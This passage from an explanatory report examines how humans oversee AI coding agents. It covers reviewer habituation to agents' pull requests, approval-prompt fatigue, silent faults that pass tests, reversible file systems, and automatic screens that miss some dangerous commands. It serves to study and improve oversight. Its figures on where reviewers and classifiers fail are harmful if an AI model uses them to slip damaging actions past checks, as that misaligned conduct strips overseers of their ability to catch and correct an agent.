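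A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and in the Berlin experiments the benefit of seeing one failure seemed to last through 20 correct diagnoses, so it is too early to say that the effect fades this quickly.

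More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An agent can write code that its user could not have written, which leaves the user poorly equipped to review it. Silent faults were common in this experiment, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when they are rare.

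### Habituation or justified trust

Experiments last an hour or two, but reviewers may work with agents for months. Many do so on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A coding agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that a human reviewer may approve, comment on or send back for revision.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The increase from the first half to the second was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

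Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals. Approvals rose much more clearly with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the pull requests did not get smaller. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

But the study does not measure missed faults. Suppose reviewers go from approving 30 of every 100 pull requests to approving 37. The seven extra could be faulty ones that reviewers missed because they had stopped looking closely, or sound ones that they approved because the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all four of the main agents they studied received updates during the period.

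The fall in comments could reflect better code rather than less careful review. Reviewers usually comment when they find something to correct or discuss, so they would comment less if agents' work needed fewer corrections, even if they still read every line. The approval rate would also rise, because it counts reviews, not pull requests. A pull request approved after two rounds of comments produces one approval in three reviews, while one approved after a single round produces one in two.

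Habituation to agents and improvements in the agents would both raise approvals only for agents' work, so the comparison with human-written code cannot distinguish between them. Approvals are linked more strongly to reviewers' experience than to the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. However, each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate. Reviewers could also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would justify their growing trust.

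Tracing approved changes to later bugs would be a better test. Researchers could also insert known faults, with the consent of the projects involved. Anthropic's test similarly inserted dangerous commands, and its testers caught fewer of them after many prompts. That makes habituation on GitHub more plausible, but reading a pull request takes more time and deliberation than answering a prompt.

### More actions than a person can read

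Even alert reviewers may not have time to check everything an agent does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees objected that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Suppose a developer receives 200 approval prompts a day. Spending 20 seconds on each would take more than an hour. Spending three seconds on each would take ten minutes, but three seconds is hardly long enough to read an unfamiliar command, let alone work out its effects. Running three agents at once would triple the number of prompts, and the developer would also have to remember what each agent is supposed to be doing.

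Supervision can be tiring even when the agent saves work. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave this rating to reviewing code they had not written.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error. Even with a good plan, the work can go wrong, because problems such as the missing ticket price arise only once the agent has started.

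### Tests, reversible actions and automatic screening

Tests can supply some of the reference marks that agents' work otherwise lacks. A test that checks whether a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero gives the same result however tired the reviewer is, and it can run after every change. But tests check only what someone thought to include. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, all the silent faults passed the tests provided, and one participant reported assuming that passing meant the solution was correct.

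It also matters who writes the tests. If an agent misreads a requirement about refunds, it may repeat the error in both the program and the test. A person can make the test more independent by writing down the expected result before seeing the agent's code.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a missed error. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command has changed. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them in place, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual arrangement (99%) and needed fewer interventions from the user.

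The user still has to pick out the bad changes in the final review, and can miss them there as in any other check. Some actions also cannot be undone. Leaks of passwords and other secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, and restoring a file does not make a leaked password secret again. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for hard-to-reverse ones.

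Automatic screening avoids lapses caused by boredom, but it still misses actions it should stop. Anthropic's automatic reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its test. Yan evaluated a different classifier, which sorted agents' tools by what they could do so that a user's rules could apply to them. When a rule prohibited a category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user raised unnecessary interruptions to 7% and reduced misses only to 11%, because the classifier had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes.

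Screening also leaves the person with the doubtful cases. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, two of them dangerous, and a screen flags 89% of dangerous actions and 2% of safe ones. The person then sees about 22 prompts a week instead of 1,000, and roughly one in 12 is dangerous. The screen misses a dangerous action about once every four or five weeks. If the person approves 46% of the flagged dangerous actions, as Yan's participants did with unrequested ones, nearly one more gets through every week, so most of the remaining risk comes from the person's approvals.
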